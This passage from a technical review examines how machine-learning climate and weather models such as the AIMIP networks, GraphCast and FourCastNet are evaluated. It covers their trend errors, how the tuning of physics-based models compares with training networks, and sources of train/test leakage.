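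Some runs show realistic warming partly because of a fault. In both ArchesWeather models, land temperature jumps suddenly between 1981 and 1994, in a year that varies between runs. The jump begins in the stratosphere. An upward jump early in the record steepens a straight line fitted through all 34 years. When Baxter and colleagues allowed for the jumps, the ratio of land warming to ocean warming fell by 34 per cent in ArchesWeather and by 19 per cent in ArchesWeatherGen.

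A network can also reproduce a trend without the changes that normally accompany it. The southern hemisphere's summer jet stream has moved towards the pole, and most of the networks reproduce this shift. Theory and physics-based models link the shift to a growing temperature contrast between the subtropics and the Antarctic at an altitude of about 10 kilometres, but ACE2.1-ERA5 and ArchesWeatherGen shift the jet without any increase in that contrast. Across all the networks' runs, the two trends have a correlation of 0.68, so only some models lack the link.

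The networks fall short most consistently on regional wind trends. None of their runs reached ERA5's value on the index of summer winds over the North Atlantic and Europe, but this could have been only because they placed the winds slightly wrong. Baxter and colleagues therefore added a measure of strength that does not depend on position. ERA5 scores 1.19 on it, against 0.19 to 0.75 for the AIMIP runs and 0.15 to 0.68 for the physics-based models, so the simulated pattern is too weak. One suggested cause in physics-based models is a weak response to particles from air pollution. The AIMIP networks have no pollution input, but the ERA5 winds they were trained on include the effects of pollution.

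The networks also underestimate how the upper-level winds on either side of the equator responded to changes in the tropical Pacific. Missing inputs are a poor explanation, because sea surface temperature largely drives that response and was an input to every network. The physics-based models produced a stronger response from the same kind of input.

These failures suggest that most of the AIMIP networks did not memorise their training data wholesale. Their main weakness over decades is that they learned too little of the slow changes in the record. Memorising is clearest in the one model that predicts the complete atmosphere directly from SST and date.

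### Short forecasts

Weather forecasting provides some evidence that networks can do as well after their training years as during them. Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026), in *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, compared wind forecasts with measurements from 12 stations on coasts, in fjords and in a valley. They tested FourCastNet 3, whose training data end in 2016, and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, whose training data end in 2017. The forecasts were for 6 to 72 hours ahead and covered 2010 to 2022, which includes years during and after each model's training period. Typical errors were about 3 metres per second. The difference in error between training years and later years was 0.01 metres per second for FourCastNet 3 and 0.05 for GraphCast, and neither was statistically significant.

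This test could easily miss a modest loss of skill. ERA5 differs from the station measurements by 2.71 metres per second, largely because its grid is too coarse for fjords and mountains. The two networks start from ERA5 and were trained to reproduce it, and their errors are only about a quarter of a metre per second larger than ERA5's. For FourCastNet 3, the statistical uncertainty in the comparison is about ±0.1 metres per second, which is a large part of that difference.

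Some years are also harder to forecast than others, so Chen and colleagues compared each network with ECMWF's physics-based forecast for the same year. In 2016 and 2017, neither FourCastNet 3 nor GraphCast was significantly worse than ECMWF. From 2018 to 2022, FourCastNet 3 was significantly worse every year, by 0.07 to 0.11 metres per second, and GraphCast was significantly worse in four of the five years. The timing could reflect a small loss of skill once the training data ended, or improvements at ECMWF, which regularly upgrades its forecasting system while the networks stay fixed. The gap did not keep widening after 2018, as it probably would have if the networks were steadily going out of date.

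Short forecasts should suffer less than climate simulations. A forecast for January 2022 starts from the observed atmosphere of that month, including the current phase of the QBO and level of warming. The network has to carry that state forward for only 12 six-hour steps to reach 72 hours. An AIMIP run that began in 1978 has to produce the atmosphere of 2022 from SST after tens of thousands of steps. cBottle has to produce it from SST with no earlier state.

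The training data also suit six-hour prediction better. Thirty-six years contain more than 50,000 six-hour steps (though neighbouring steps are similar) but only about 15 QBO cycles and one warming trend. The full state of the atmosphere largely determines the next six hours, so a network given that state has less random variation to fit than one given only SST.

Wind speed at a few stations may be a lenient test of this, since it may not change much as the climate warms. The results for temperature are less reassuring. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined forecasts of land temperature for the five northern winters from 2020–21 to 2024–25. Forecasts from an earlier version of FourCastNet, trained on data up to 2015, were on average 0.35 K too cold two days ahead and 0.45 K nine days ahead. Those from Huawei's Pangu-Weather, trained on data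 up to 2017, were too cold by 0.26 K and 0.07 K at the same lead times. The temperature patterns in both sets of forecasts most resembled ERA5 from 15 to 20 years earlier.

Part of this bias may arise because the forecasts started from the US weather service's analyses but Landsberg and Barnes scored them against ERA5, and the two may differ slightly in temperature. They also did not score forecasts from the training years, so the bias might have been present in those years too. But a general offset would not explain why the error was concentrated in warm conditions. The warmest tenth of FourCastNet's nine-day forecasts were 0.91 K too cold, while the coldest tenth had almost no bias. Days as warm as the warmest tenth of recent winter days are also two to three times rarer in the training data than days as cold as the coldest tenth.

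Landsberg and Barnes found a similar bias in a long simulation with ACE2-ERA5. For the winters of 1996 to 2010, which its developers had kept out of the training data, the simulated land was 0.35 K too cold, and its climate again resembled that of 15 to 20 years earlier. The model had been given the actual carbon dioxide concentrations and trained on warmer years after 2010, but the average date of its training data was about 1975.

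## Whether tuning physics-based models raises the same objection

Developers also tune physics-based models to observations and later compare them with observations from the same decades. Someone could argue that if this is acceptable, so is scoring a neural network on its training years. Ullrich and colleagues note that tuning can bring a physics-based model closer to the observations, just as training can lead a network to reproduce them without learning the underlying physics. How closely tuning resembles training depends on what developers adjust and which observations they adjust it to match.

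### What developers tune

Physics-based models use approximate formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes, and these formulas contain numbers that neither theory nor measurement fixes exactly. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) defines tuning as adjusting those numbers to make the whole model agree with chosen aspects of the observed climate. *Tuning the climate of a global model* (Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues, 2012) notes that some of the numbers do not correspond to anything observable.

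Modellers tune mainly to keep the simulated global temperature steady at a realistic level. If the model planet absorbs more sunlight than it loses as heat at the top of the atmosphere, it warms until the two balance. In MPI-ESM1.2, a model from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, each degree of warming sends about 1.65 more watts per square metre back to space, so an error of 1 watt per square metre would eventually shift the global temperature by about 0.6 K. The Earth absorbs roughly 240 watts per square metre of sunlight, so an error of less than half a per cent matters, and a small change to the clouds can cause or correct it. Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues also list sea ice, clouds and winds among the usual tuning targets.

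Modellers have mostly tuned physics-based models by hand, through trial and error, but some now automate the process. *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model with machine-learning-based emulators and history matching* describes a method that explores many settings with a fast statistical approximation of the model, then discards those that disagree with observations. The procedure brought the energy budget to between 0 and 1 watt per square metre. People still have to choose the targets and decide how closely the model must match them.

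Modellers disagree about whether to tune towards the observed warming as well. In a survey of 23 modelling centres by Hourdin and colleagues, 35 per cent called twentieth-century warming an important target and 30 per cent said they would not consider it. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, disputes a press report that nearly every model had been calibrated precisely to the twentieth-century record. In the generation of models then in use, warming between 1900 and 1999 ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C, far too wide a range for precise tuning.

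Readers often can't tell how a particular centre tuned its model. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers left tuning out of their papers because they saw it as engineering more than science, or feared helping people who question climate projections. Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017) warn in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers* that without records of tuning, people may mistake a fitted result for a successful prediction, or the reverse.

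### A model tuned to match observed warming

In *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*, Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) give an unusually frank account of tuning to the temperature record. In 2013 their institute finished correcting programming errors in the atmosphere part of its previous model. The corrected version had an equilibrium climate sensitivity (the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide) of about 7 K, twice that of its predecessor. Low clouds over the tropical oceans now dissipated quickly as the climate warmed, which let in more sunlight.

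The predecessor, with a sensitivity of 3.5 K, had already warmed more than the real world over the twentieth century, so the new version was bound to do worse. The developers did not want to undo their corrections and had no plans at the time to add more cooling from aerosols, airborne particles, many from pollution, that reflect sunlight and alter clouds. They decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3 K.

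Measuring the sensitivity of the full model takes weeks or months, because the ocean has to settle first. The developers found a shortcut that took one night. They ran the atmosphere with observed SST, ran it again with SST raised by 4 K everywhere, and measured how much the energy budget at the top of the atmosphere changed for each degree. That number is the feedback, λ. With a weaker feedback, the planet has to warm more to get rid of the same extra energy, so

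new sensitivity ≈ old sensitivity × (old λ / new λ)

In the corrected model λ had halved, which is how they arrived at 7 K.

The most effective remedy was to increase the rate at which air in shallow clouds mixes with its surroundings, at first by a factor of ten. Stronger mixing leaves more moisture at cloud level, so cloud cover shrinks less in a warmer climate. After further adjustments, the sensitivity rose again to nearly 5 K. Some of the other settings that lowered it also thinned the Arctic sea ice or dried tropical land, so the developers had to compromise. The finished model has a sensitivity of about 2.8 K. The developers then compared observed temperatures since 1850 with 100 historical simulations from a sister version that has the same atmosphere. The average of the runs follows the observations closely, and the observations only occasionally fall outside the range of the runs.

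This match shows that the tuning worked. It is much weaker evidence that the Earth's sensitivity is close to 2.8 K, because a quite different model could warm by the same amount. Mauritsen and Roeckner approximate the warming as

warming ≈ F / (λ + 0.96)

where F is the total forcing in watts per square metre and 0.96 represents the heat that passes into the deep ocean. For the tuned model λ is 1.65, and for a version with a sensitivity of 7 K it is about 0.85. Under the same forcing the second version warms 44 per cent more. But if its forcing were 31 per cent weaker, because aerosols cooled the planet more, the two would warm equally.

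The two models would then warm by different amounts in the future, when carbon dioxide is likely to dominate and aerosol cooling is unlikely to grow. By the same formula, another 4.1 watts per square metre, the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, would warm the tuned model by about 1.6 K and the other by about 2.3 K, and both would warm further as the deep ocean warms. Mauritsen and Roeckner therefore call a reasonable match with past warming a necessary but insufficient test.

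The timing of the warming also provides some evidence. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little. When Mauritsen and Roeckner combined a sensitivity of 7 K with strong aerosol cooling in a simple two-layer model, the total warming came out right, but the 1960s to the early 2000s were too cold. The tuned model avoids this error. Its developers tuned it to a target sensitivity and did not fit the temperature curve year by year, so the curve could have come out wrong. A high sensitivity could still fit the record if the pattern of ocean warming has so far held back the rise in global average temperature.

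### Whether used data can support a model

The philosopher John Worrall holds that only "use-novel" data, meaning data not used to fix a theory's adjustable parts, can support the theory in general. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, illustrate this with the planets, which at times seem to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemaic astronomers adjusted their Earth-centred theory to reproduce these backward loops. On Worrall's view, the loops support Copernicus's theory because they follow from its basic geometry, but they only show which version of Ptolemy's theory fits best. Using data both to tune a model and to support it is called double-counting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science*, a common view is that data used in tuning cannot be used again in evaluation.

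In an earlier paper, Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, reject that rule on Bayesian grounds. For a Bayesian, evidence E favours one model over another if the first model made E more probable. A model M with adjustable parameters is a family of versions, one for each setting, so its probability for the evidence is a weighted average:

Pr(E | M) = Pr(E | setting 1) × Pr(setting 1 | M) + Pr(E | setting 2) × Pr(setting 2 | M) + …

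The weights, Pr(setting | M), are how plausible each setting was before anyone looked at E. E raises the probability of the settings that fit it, which amounts to tuning, and it can also raise or lower the probability of the whole family. The calculation counts each piece of evidence only once, although that evidence affects both probabilities.

Suppose the record shows a warming of 0.8 K, to the nearest tenth of a degree, and one of two models must be right. The rigid model can produce five values, from 0.6 to 1.0 K, depending on an uncertain parameter. The flexible model can produce 20 values, from 0.1 to 2.0 K. The example ignores internal variability and treats all settings of a given model as equally plausible beforehand. Both models match the record exactly after tuning, so their errors don't help in choosing between them. But before tuning, the observed value had a probability of 1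 in 5 under the rigid model and only 1 in 20 under the flexible one. Someone who started at even odds should now be 80 per cent confident in the rigid model, based only on the data used to tune both.

| Situation | Rigid model's probability for 0.8 K | Flexible model's probability for 0.8 K | Confidence in the rigid model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% |
| "Rigid" model can also produce all 20 values | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
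| Rigid model fits only with an implausible setting | 0.01 | 0.05 | 17% |

Worrall's rule holds in the second row. Steele and Werndl credit the philosopher Gerhard Schurz with the point that fitting cannot support a theory that would have fitted any other data equally well. In the third row, the rigid model might fit the record only with more aerosol cooling than chemistry makes likely. The record would then count against the model, even though the tuned version fits perfectly.

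The calculation goes wrong if the record has already influenced the weights. Steele and Werndl compare this to a detective who suspects a rich lady because of an earring at the crime scene, and then cites the earring as further evidence against her. Climate modellers could easily make this mistake. If the rigid model produces only moderate warming because earlier developers discarded versions that warmed too much, its 1 in 5 partly reflects the record. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that past generations of models contained fewer highly sensitive ones than random variation would suggest, and that developers may have discarded some. They also say that their own target of 3 K reflected their "collective experience" in 2014.

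### Why the statistical method matters

In their 2016 paper, Steele and Werndl find that whether double-counting is legitimate depends on the statistical method. They describe a study of surface humidity from 1973 to 2003 in which researchers estimated how strongly natural and human influences had contributed to the observed change. The estimate for the human contribution was clearly different from zero, so the researchers concluded that natural influences alone could not explain the trend. Classical hypothesis testing permits this use of the same observations both to set the size of the human contribution and to show that the model had to include it.

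Cross-validation, which predicts each data point from a fit to all the others, is stricter. Steele and Werndl try it on six invented points. A model with two inputs fits all six slightly better than a model with one, but cross-validation favours the simpler model, which misses the left-out points by 13.8 on average, compared with 19.0 for the other. The Akaike information criterion also favours the simpler model, without leaving any points out. It adds a penalty that grows with the number of fitted parameters, to offset the tendency of training error to understate the error on new data. Both methods use all the data for the final fit, so they double-count, but they allow for it.

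That allowance is hard to calculate for a climate record. Both methods assume that the data points are independent and come from a process that doesn't change, and data from a century of warming meet neither condition.

Mathias Frisch defends a weaker preference for prediction. In *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (Frisch, 2014), he argues that a successful prediction can reveal good features of a model that are otherwise hard to detect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his 2015 paper, a fit achieved by tuning supports a model's other predictions of the same variable less than an untuned fit does. The untuned fit loses this advantage if scientists already have good reason to think the model represents the important processes correctly.

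Frisch's argument applies more strongly to neural networks. The Hamburg developers could identify shallow clouds as the source of their model's high sensitivity and compare the mechanism with other research. A network's parameters have no individual meaning, so its developers depend more on successful predictions to tell whether it has learned the right processes.

### How tuning compares with training

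Tuning usually adjusts a few parameters, while a learned climate model typically has millions. This is a difference of degree, and counting parameters somewhat exaggerates it. Mauritsen and Roeckner suggest that tuning could include any change made to a model in response to its results. Many current models contain code from earlier generations, so they reflect decades of such changes even when their official list of tuned parameters is short.

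The difference is still large enough to affect what a good fit means. The Hamburg model could not have matched just any record, and its developers estimate that it would have warmed about 0.5 K too much without retuning. A network large enough to fit random labels is closer to the second row of the table, though not necessarily in it, since several AIMIP networks missed trends in their own training data. But nobody can work out the right row for a network without knowing how plausible each combination of its millions of parameters was beforehand, which is unknown.

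Physical laws only partly constrain physics-based models. Ullrich and colleagues point out that most of these models explicitly conserve only mass and, to a lesser degree, energy, and that conserving both puts no useful limit on climate sensitivity. The Hamburg case supports this, because the sensitivity fell from 7 K to 2.8 K while the basic laws stayed the same. So for the response of clouds to warming, the two kinds of model again differ only in degree, because both depend on choices guided by observations.

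Physics-based models and trained networks differ fundamentally in how they estimate the direct effect of carbon dioxide. A physics-based model calculates how much heat the gas traps using the physics of radiation, without the temperature record. A network trained only on ERA5 has to infer the effect from the historical record, if it receives carbon dioxide data at all. Hybrid models can share this weakness if their network also calculates how radiation heats and cools the air.

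Tuning also leaves more of the record unused than training does. A centre that tunes only the energy budget can still learn something by comparing its model with observed rainfall trends, even if the developers have already seen them. When the Hamburg centre lowered its model's climate sensitivity, it fitted nearly the same quantity as the one scored in a test of global warming, but it did not use regional changes directly. Training on ERA5 uses every variable the network predicts, at every grid point, in every training year. The network can still fail a test on those years, but none of the variables it predicts is use-novel for that period.

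GFDL-CM4, the physics-based benchmark that most AIMIP networks beat over 1979 to 2014, was also influenced by observations. Mauritsen and Roeckner report that its laboratory took the temperature record into account when tuning aerosol forcing and climate sensitivity. But in a prescribed-ocean run, the observed SST already supplies most of the global warming, so that tuning gives GFDL-CM4 little help in matching ERA5's average climate at each place.

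## How test information reaches the model despite a split

Setting years aside for testing works only if nothing about those years affects the model. Leakage happens when information about the test data influences the model or the choice of model. It can happen even when a developer never trains on a test year, and it usually makes the test score look too good.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, looked for papers documenting errors in fields that had adopted machine learning. They found 22 such papers in 17 fields, all reporting leakage and together identifying 294 affected studies. Kapoor and Narayanan treat that number as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers had read the studies without checking the code. They also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars, where complex models seemed to do far better than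 logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

They distinguish eight types of leakage. The right-hand column applies each of them to climate modelling.

| Type of leakage | What goes wrong | Example from climate modelling |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | The developer scores the model on its training data | Ranking AIMIP networks over 1979 to 2014 |
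| Preprocessing | Test data affect how the developer prepares the training data | Removing a trend fitted to the whole record |
| Feature selection | Test data affect the choice of inputs | Keeping the inputs that work best in the test years |
| Duplicates | The same data occur in both sets | One station record under two names |
| Illegitimate inputs | An input gives away the answer | Giving a forecast model rainfall from the day it has to predict |
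| Temporal leakage | Training data come from after the test data | Claiming skill for the future from a test on 2001 to 2010 after training on later years |
| Dependence | Training and test cases are related | Testing on the day after a training day |
| Sampling bias | Test cases do not represent the cases of interest | Testing in one region and claiming skill everywhere |

Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage because it also leads to overestimates of performance. This stretches the term, since no information passes from the test data to the model. Whether a split has leakage can also depend on what the researcher claims. ACE2-ERA5's test decade lies between training years, which counts as leakage only if the claim is about predicting the future.

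In most scientific work, the researcher has all the data from the beginning, whereas the organisers of a modelling competition keep the test data secret. Kapoor and Narayanan say that leakage often occurs because researchers have this access. Climate modellers who use ERA5 also have all the data from the beginning.

### Averages, trends and scaling

Before training, developers often subtract averages, remove trends and rescale variables, using statistics calculated from the data. If they calculate those statistics from the full record before splitting it, the test years influence the training data.

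In *Taking the Garbage Out of Data-Driven Prediction Across Climate Timescales*, Furtado, Molina and colleagues (2025) removed the trend from monthly ERA5 temperatures in two ways, with 2011 to 2024 as the test period. They fitted one trend to 1940–2010 and the other to 1940–2024, which includes the test period. The second method made the detrended temperatures of the test period 54 per cent cooler. This figure measures a change in the data, not in a model's skill. It presumably refers to how far the temperatures lie above the trend, since a percentage of an absolute temperature would mean little.

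A simple calculation gives a similar number. Suppose warming since 1940 had grown with the square of the time elapsed and reached 1.5 K in 2024. The test years would lie on average 0.30 K above a straight line fitted to 1940–2010 and extended to 2024. A line fitted to the whole period is steeper, so they would lie only 0.14 K above it, or 52 per cent less. Using the second line as the trend would therefore roughly halve the average error of a model that always predicted "no departure from the trend", although the model would be no better.

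Rescaling does much less harm. Developers usually subtract each variable's average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread. If the test decade were 0.5 K warmer than the 36 training years, including that decade in the calculation would shift the average by about 0.11 K, while temperatures differ by tens of degrees between the tropics and the poles. A network can easily absorb such a small, constant shift. *Machine learning validation* (Luise, Kuehnert and Dramsch, 2026), a set of ECMWF training slides, still lists scaling before splitting as a standard example of leakage, and it is easy to avoid.

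Furtado and colleagues recommend splitting the data first, then calculating averages, trends and scaling factors without the test years and applying those same values to the test data. Luise and colleagues advise processing the training and validation sets independently. Subtracting the test decade's own average, which is one possible reading of that advice, would remove the decade's warming from the test.

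Seasonal forecasting has a similar problem. Centres rerun their forecasts for past years and measure each of these hindcasts as a departure from the hindcast average. Furtado and colleagues warn that hindcasts often cover only 10 to 20 years, so the average can include years later than the one being forecast and inflate the apparent skill. The average also includes the forecast year itself. With ten years, this shrinks each observed departure by a tenth, which lowers the squared error of a forecast of average conditions by 19 per cent.

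### Neighbouring days and stations

Many machine-learning studies split their data into training and test sets at random. This works when the cases are unrelated, but each day's weather resembles the next day's, and nearby places share the same storms. Luise and colleagues point out that randomly splitting a time series makes the test a test of interpolation, because most test days have training days on both sides.

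Alve, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *RainCheck*, measured the effect on rainfall forecasts for Bangladesh. They used 618,650 daily records from 35 stations between 1948 and 2014. Some of their models received only the station, year, month and day. Others also received recent rainfall at the station. The researchers tested each model in three ways:

- on a random fifth of the records;
- on 2005 to 2014, after training on data up to 1999;
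- on the same later years, but at stations left out of the training.

The table shows R², the share of the variation in next-day rainfall that a forecast explains. A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the overall average. The simple benchmark, climatology, predicts the long-term average for the station and time of year. For new stations, it uses the average of the training stations. Random forest and gradient boosting both combine many decision trees.

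| Forecast | Random split | Later years | Later years, new stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 0.128 | 0.140 | 0.097 |
| Random forest, date and station only | 0.193 | 0.080 | −0.010 |
| Gradient boosting, date and station only | 0.165 | 0.088 | −0.028 |
| Random forest, with recent rainfall | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.170 |

The two models given only the date and station seemed to beat climatology with a random split but did worse than it on later years. Climatology itself did slightly better on the later years, so those years were not harder to predict.

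The random split helped because about 80 per cent of the other stations' records for any test day were in the training data, so a flexible model could learn that a particular date had been wet across the country. The median correlation between two stations' rainfall on the same day was only 0.31. Even so, if every pair of stations had that correlation, one neighbour would explain about 10 per cent of the variation at the test station, and the average of 27 neighbours would explain about 29 per cent. Alve and colleagues checked this directly by giving a model the actual rainfall at all the other stations on the day it had to predict. In the later years, its R² rose from 0.08 to 0.37.

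Leakage may not explain the whole drop in scores. The date input includes the year, and every test year was later than any year in the training data. A decision tree can only treat those later years like the last ones in its training data. When the year and station were removed from a model that also used recent rainfall, its forecasts of whether it would rain improved, and their error reduction relative to climatology rose from 7.4 to 9.1 per cent.

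The random forest that was given recent rainfall as an input scored almost the same on the random split as on later years. This input gave it useful information about the current weather, so memorised dates added little.

### Blocks and gaps

Furtado and colleagues recommend splitting the record into continuous blocks, with a gap between the training and test blocks to keep neighbouring days apart. The gap should be long compared with the timescale of whatever the model predicts. They also suggest keeping natural episodes whole. An El Niño usually spans the turn of the year, so a split by calendar year can put half of it in the training data and half in the test data.

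The gaps left between training and test data vary widely. Alve and colleagues left five years. In *Every Fixed Metric Has a Blind Spot*, Elberkennou, Demler and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish ERA5 from weather-model output. They set aside seven consecutive days of each month for testing and dropped the four days on either side. If the correlation between one day's weather and another's halves with every two days between them, a four-day gap reduces it to a quarter. Sea surface temperatures can stay unusually warm or cold for months, so the same gap barely reduces their correlation.

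AIMIP leaves no gap between the training and test periods, since training data may run to 31 December 2014 and the test period starts the next day. This matters little for a ten-year average, because even if the first month of the test were closely related to the training data, it would be less than one per cent of the test period.

A model may have to work in places without measurements, for example to map forest biomass (the mass of living plants) from scattered survey plots. Leaving out blocks of time does not test this, so researchers can use spatial cross-validation, which leaves out whole regions in turn and tests the model on each. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) found that models of forest biomass performed poorly in such a test.

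Wadoux and colleagues objected in 2021 that spatial blocking can be too pessimistic. If a map only has to fill in the forest between survey plots, most places on it are fairly close to a plot, so a test far from every plot is harder than the map's actual task. The harder test is appropriate when the map has to extend into an unsurveyed region. Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan do not count dependence between training and test data as leakage when the claim concerns cases with the same dependence.

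Furtado and colleagues note that spatial blocks can also leave too little training data and that the result depends on the size and placement of the blocks. Most learned climate models predict the whole globe at once, so their developers split the data by time.

### A Swiss study that found little leakage

A split that seems likely to leak test information does not always inflate the score. In *SwAIther-Precip*, Assouline, Koch and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns coarse rainfall forecasts from ECMWF's AI weather model into maps of Switzerland on a 1-kilometre grid. They trained it on six days of every week from 2019 to 2023 and tested it on the seventh.

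The correlation between earlier and later rainfall fell below 0.2 within 12 hours at individual grid points, and after about 36 hours for the average over the whole area. For a more direct check, the researchers trained a second version only on 2019 to 2022 and scored both versions on 2023. Their main error measure compares a set of forecasts with the observed rainfall, and lower is better. The first version, trained on six days of every week, scored 0.533, and the second scored 0.507. The first version did better on squared error at places where it rained, scoring 12.2 against 13.0.

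Assouline and colleagues argue that if leakage had inflated the first version's scores, that version should have done much worse than the second on 2023. The first version had trained on other days of that year, so 2023 was not the neutral test they take it to be. If neighbouring days leaked useful information, the first version should have had an advantage. It had no clear advantage, so the conclusion that there was little leakage still seems reasonable.

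But the comparison could miss a modest effect. The second version's score came from a representative sample of 2023, so the two versions may not have been tested on exactly the same days. The choice of days matters because the second version's squared error where it rained was 13 times larger in summer than in winter.

The Swiss system receives a forecast of the day's weather as input, so memorising neighbouring days would help it little. The same is true of the Bangladesh model that received recent rainfall. Leakage between neighbouring days seems to be most serious when the inputs identify a day without describing its weather. cBottle-1.3 has inputs of this kind, and a random split of ERA5 would probably have hidden its failure to reproduce the stratospheric winds after 2014.

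### Choosing a model on the test years

Test data can influence a model that never trained on them if developers use the test years to choose the network's design, its inputs or when to stop training. The chosen version's score on those years is then partly luck, and it is possible to calculate how much luck can add.

Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good networks. Each network's test score differs from its true skill by a random amount with a standard error of σ. For a normal distribution, let φ(z) be the bell curve and Φ(z) the probability that one network's luck is below z standard errors. The probability that all 20 are below z is Φ(z)²⁰, if they are independent. The average luck of the best network is then

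E(best of 20) = σ × ∫ z · 20 φ(z) Φ(z)¹⁹ dz ≈ 1.87σ

The best-scoring of 20 equally good networks looks about 1.9 standard errors better than it is. If luck typically changes a network's error by 0.05 K, the best scorer's error will look about 0.09 K too small. The effect grows slowly with the number of networks, from 1.16 standard errors for the best of 5 to 2.51 for the best of 100.

Networks tested on the same years have correlated scores, because an easy test decade improves them all. This shared luck does not affect which network scores best. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the selection bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the best of 20 networks looks only 0.59 standard errors too good. Twenty versions of the same network therefore produce less selection bias than 20 unrelated designs, though the shared luck can still make the reported score wrong.

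Assouline and colleagues had only five years of data, so they did not set any aside for validation. They report no systematic search for the best settings, but they did compare a few options. They chose a limit on rainfall that gave an error of 0.434 over a looser one that gave 0.437, and rejected a version of the network that scored 0.447. Their main test result is also 0.434. Any selection bias is tiny compared with the improvement over the uncorrected forecasts, which scored 0.835, but it could change which of two similarly accurate systems ranks higher.

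Choosing the test data can have a similar effect. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Roque and colleagues that 46 per cent of the forecasting models compared could each be made to look the best by hand-picking four test sets. A climate modeller who reports only the variables or regions where a network does well makes it look better in the same way.

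The usual remedy is to make all such choices using the validation data. Alve and colleagues fixed their models' settings in advance, but they used the test years to choose one warning threshold for heavy rain and described the resulting score as optimistic. Furtado and colleagues recommend publishing the training, validation and test scores together, which lets readers see how much performance drops between them. Knowing how many versions the developers tried would also help.

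Even a test period kept out of training loses its value once the results are public. Henn and colleagues report that most AIMIP networks were too cold from 2015 to 2024. Developers of the next generation now know this and may adjust their designs until the error disappears. The decade would then no longer be an independent test, even if the new networks never trained on data from it.

### Observations from after the starting time

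ERA5 gives forecasts another advantage, because its estimate of the atmosphere at one moment also uses observations made later. Its twelve-hour observation windows run from 09 to 21 UTC and from 21 to 09 UTC, so the state for 12 UTC includes observations from up to nine hours afterwards, and the state for 18 UTC includes observations from up to three hours afterwards.

When a six-hour forecast starts from ERA5 at 12 UTC, its starting state already contains information from observations made at 18 UTC, the time being forecast. A forecaster working in real time would not have those observations. This advantage matters most for short forecasts and should fade as the forecast gets longer.

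Physics-based forecasts also start from states that include some later observations, so in a fair comparison, those observations must extend equally far past the start time for both forecasts. When GraphCast's developers compared it with ECMWF's physics-based forecast in 2023, they started GraphCast from ERA5 states at 06 and 18 UTC. Those states include observations from only the next three hours, about the same as the starting states of the ECMWF forecast.

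Not every study needs this adjustment. Elberkennou and colleagues started five networks from ERA5 and compared them with an ECMWF forecast that started from the centre's own analysis. They measured how realistic the forecasts looked, not whether they matched the weather on a particular day, so a few hours of later observations should make little difference.

For climate simulations, the look-ahead at the start is negligible because the simulated weather soon stops depending on the details of the starting state. In an AIMIP run, the model gets far more information about the test years from the observed SST.

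### Training data that already cover the test years

A model may already have been trained on data from the test period. The risk is greatest when developers start from a pretrained network, which has already been trained on a large collection of data. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 such networks, built to forecast time series in areas such as electricity use, traffic and finance, and found 401 datasets. Only 6 per cent of these had never been part of any model's training data. The same data often circulated under different names, which made overlaps hard to find.

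Removing the test series from the training data is not enough if related series still cover the test period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz in which a model trained on passenger numbers for other kinds of transport in Madrid predicted metro use. When the training series stopped before the test period, the model's average error was 439. When they continued through the test period, the error fell by 43 per cent to 248, although the training data still contained no metro data.

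The Madrid series were closely related, so Meyer and colleagues tried a more diluted case. They trained a small network on 484 series and used it to predict the US S&P 500 share index during the crash of early 2020. In one version, seven other share indices in the training data ended in 2019. In the other, they continued through 2020, and the extra data made up less than one per cent of the training observations. Up to 1 May, the average error was about 217 without the extra data and 190 with it. Afterwards the two errors were almost equal.

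The same could happen with climate records. A network pretrained on satellite rainfall or another reanalysis from 2015 to 2024 would already have learned about the weather in AIMIP's test decade, even if its developers had removed those years from ERA5. AIMIP rules this out by allowing only ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Furtado and colleagues mention pretraining on long simulations by physics-based models as a way around the short record. This carries less risk because a freely running simulation produces its own sequence of weather, although the physics-based model's developers may have tuned it to match observed warming.

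Meyer and colleagues propose testing only on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This is difficult in seasonal forecasting, because researchers need many past winters to measure skill. If researchers used ACE2-ERA5 to produce hindcasts for the 23 winters from 1993–94 to 2015–16, nine of those winters would fall wholly or partly in its training data, and another five wholly or partly in its validation years. Only nine would fall entirely in the test period.

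A researcher could score those nine winters separately, but the result would be much less certain. To be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, a correlation between forecasts and observations has to exceed about 0.41 with 23 independent winters and about 0.67 with nine. Reporting both results would at least show whether the apparent skill depends on the training years.

DLESyM is the only model in AIMIP whose training data are known to overlap with the test decade. The 18 months of overlap include the strong El Niño of 2015–16. Henn and colleagues accept that this may give DLESyM some advantage, but note that it did not use data from 1979 to 1982, which were available to the other groups.

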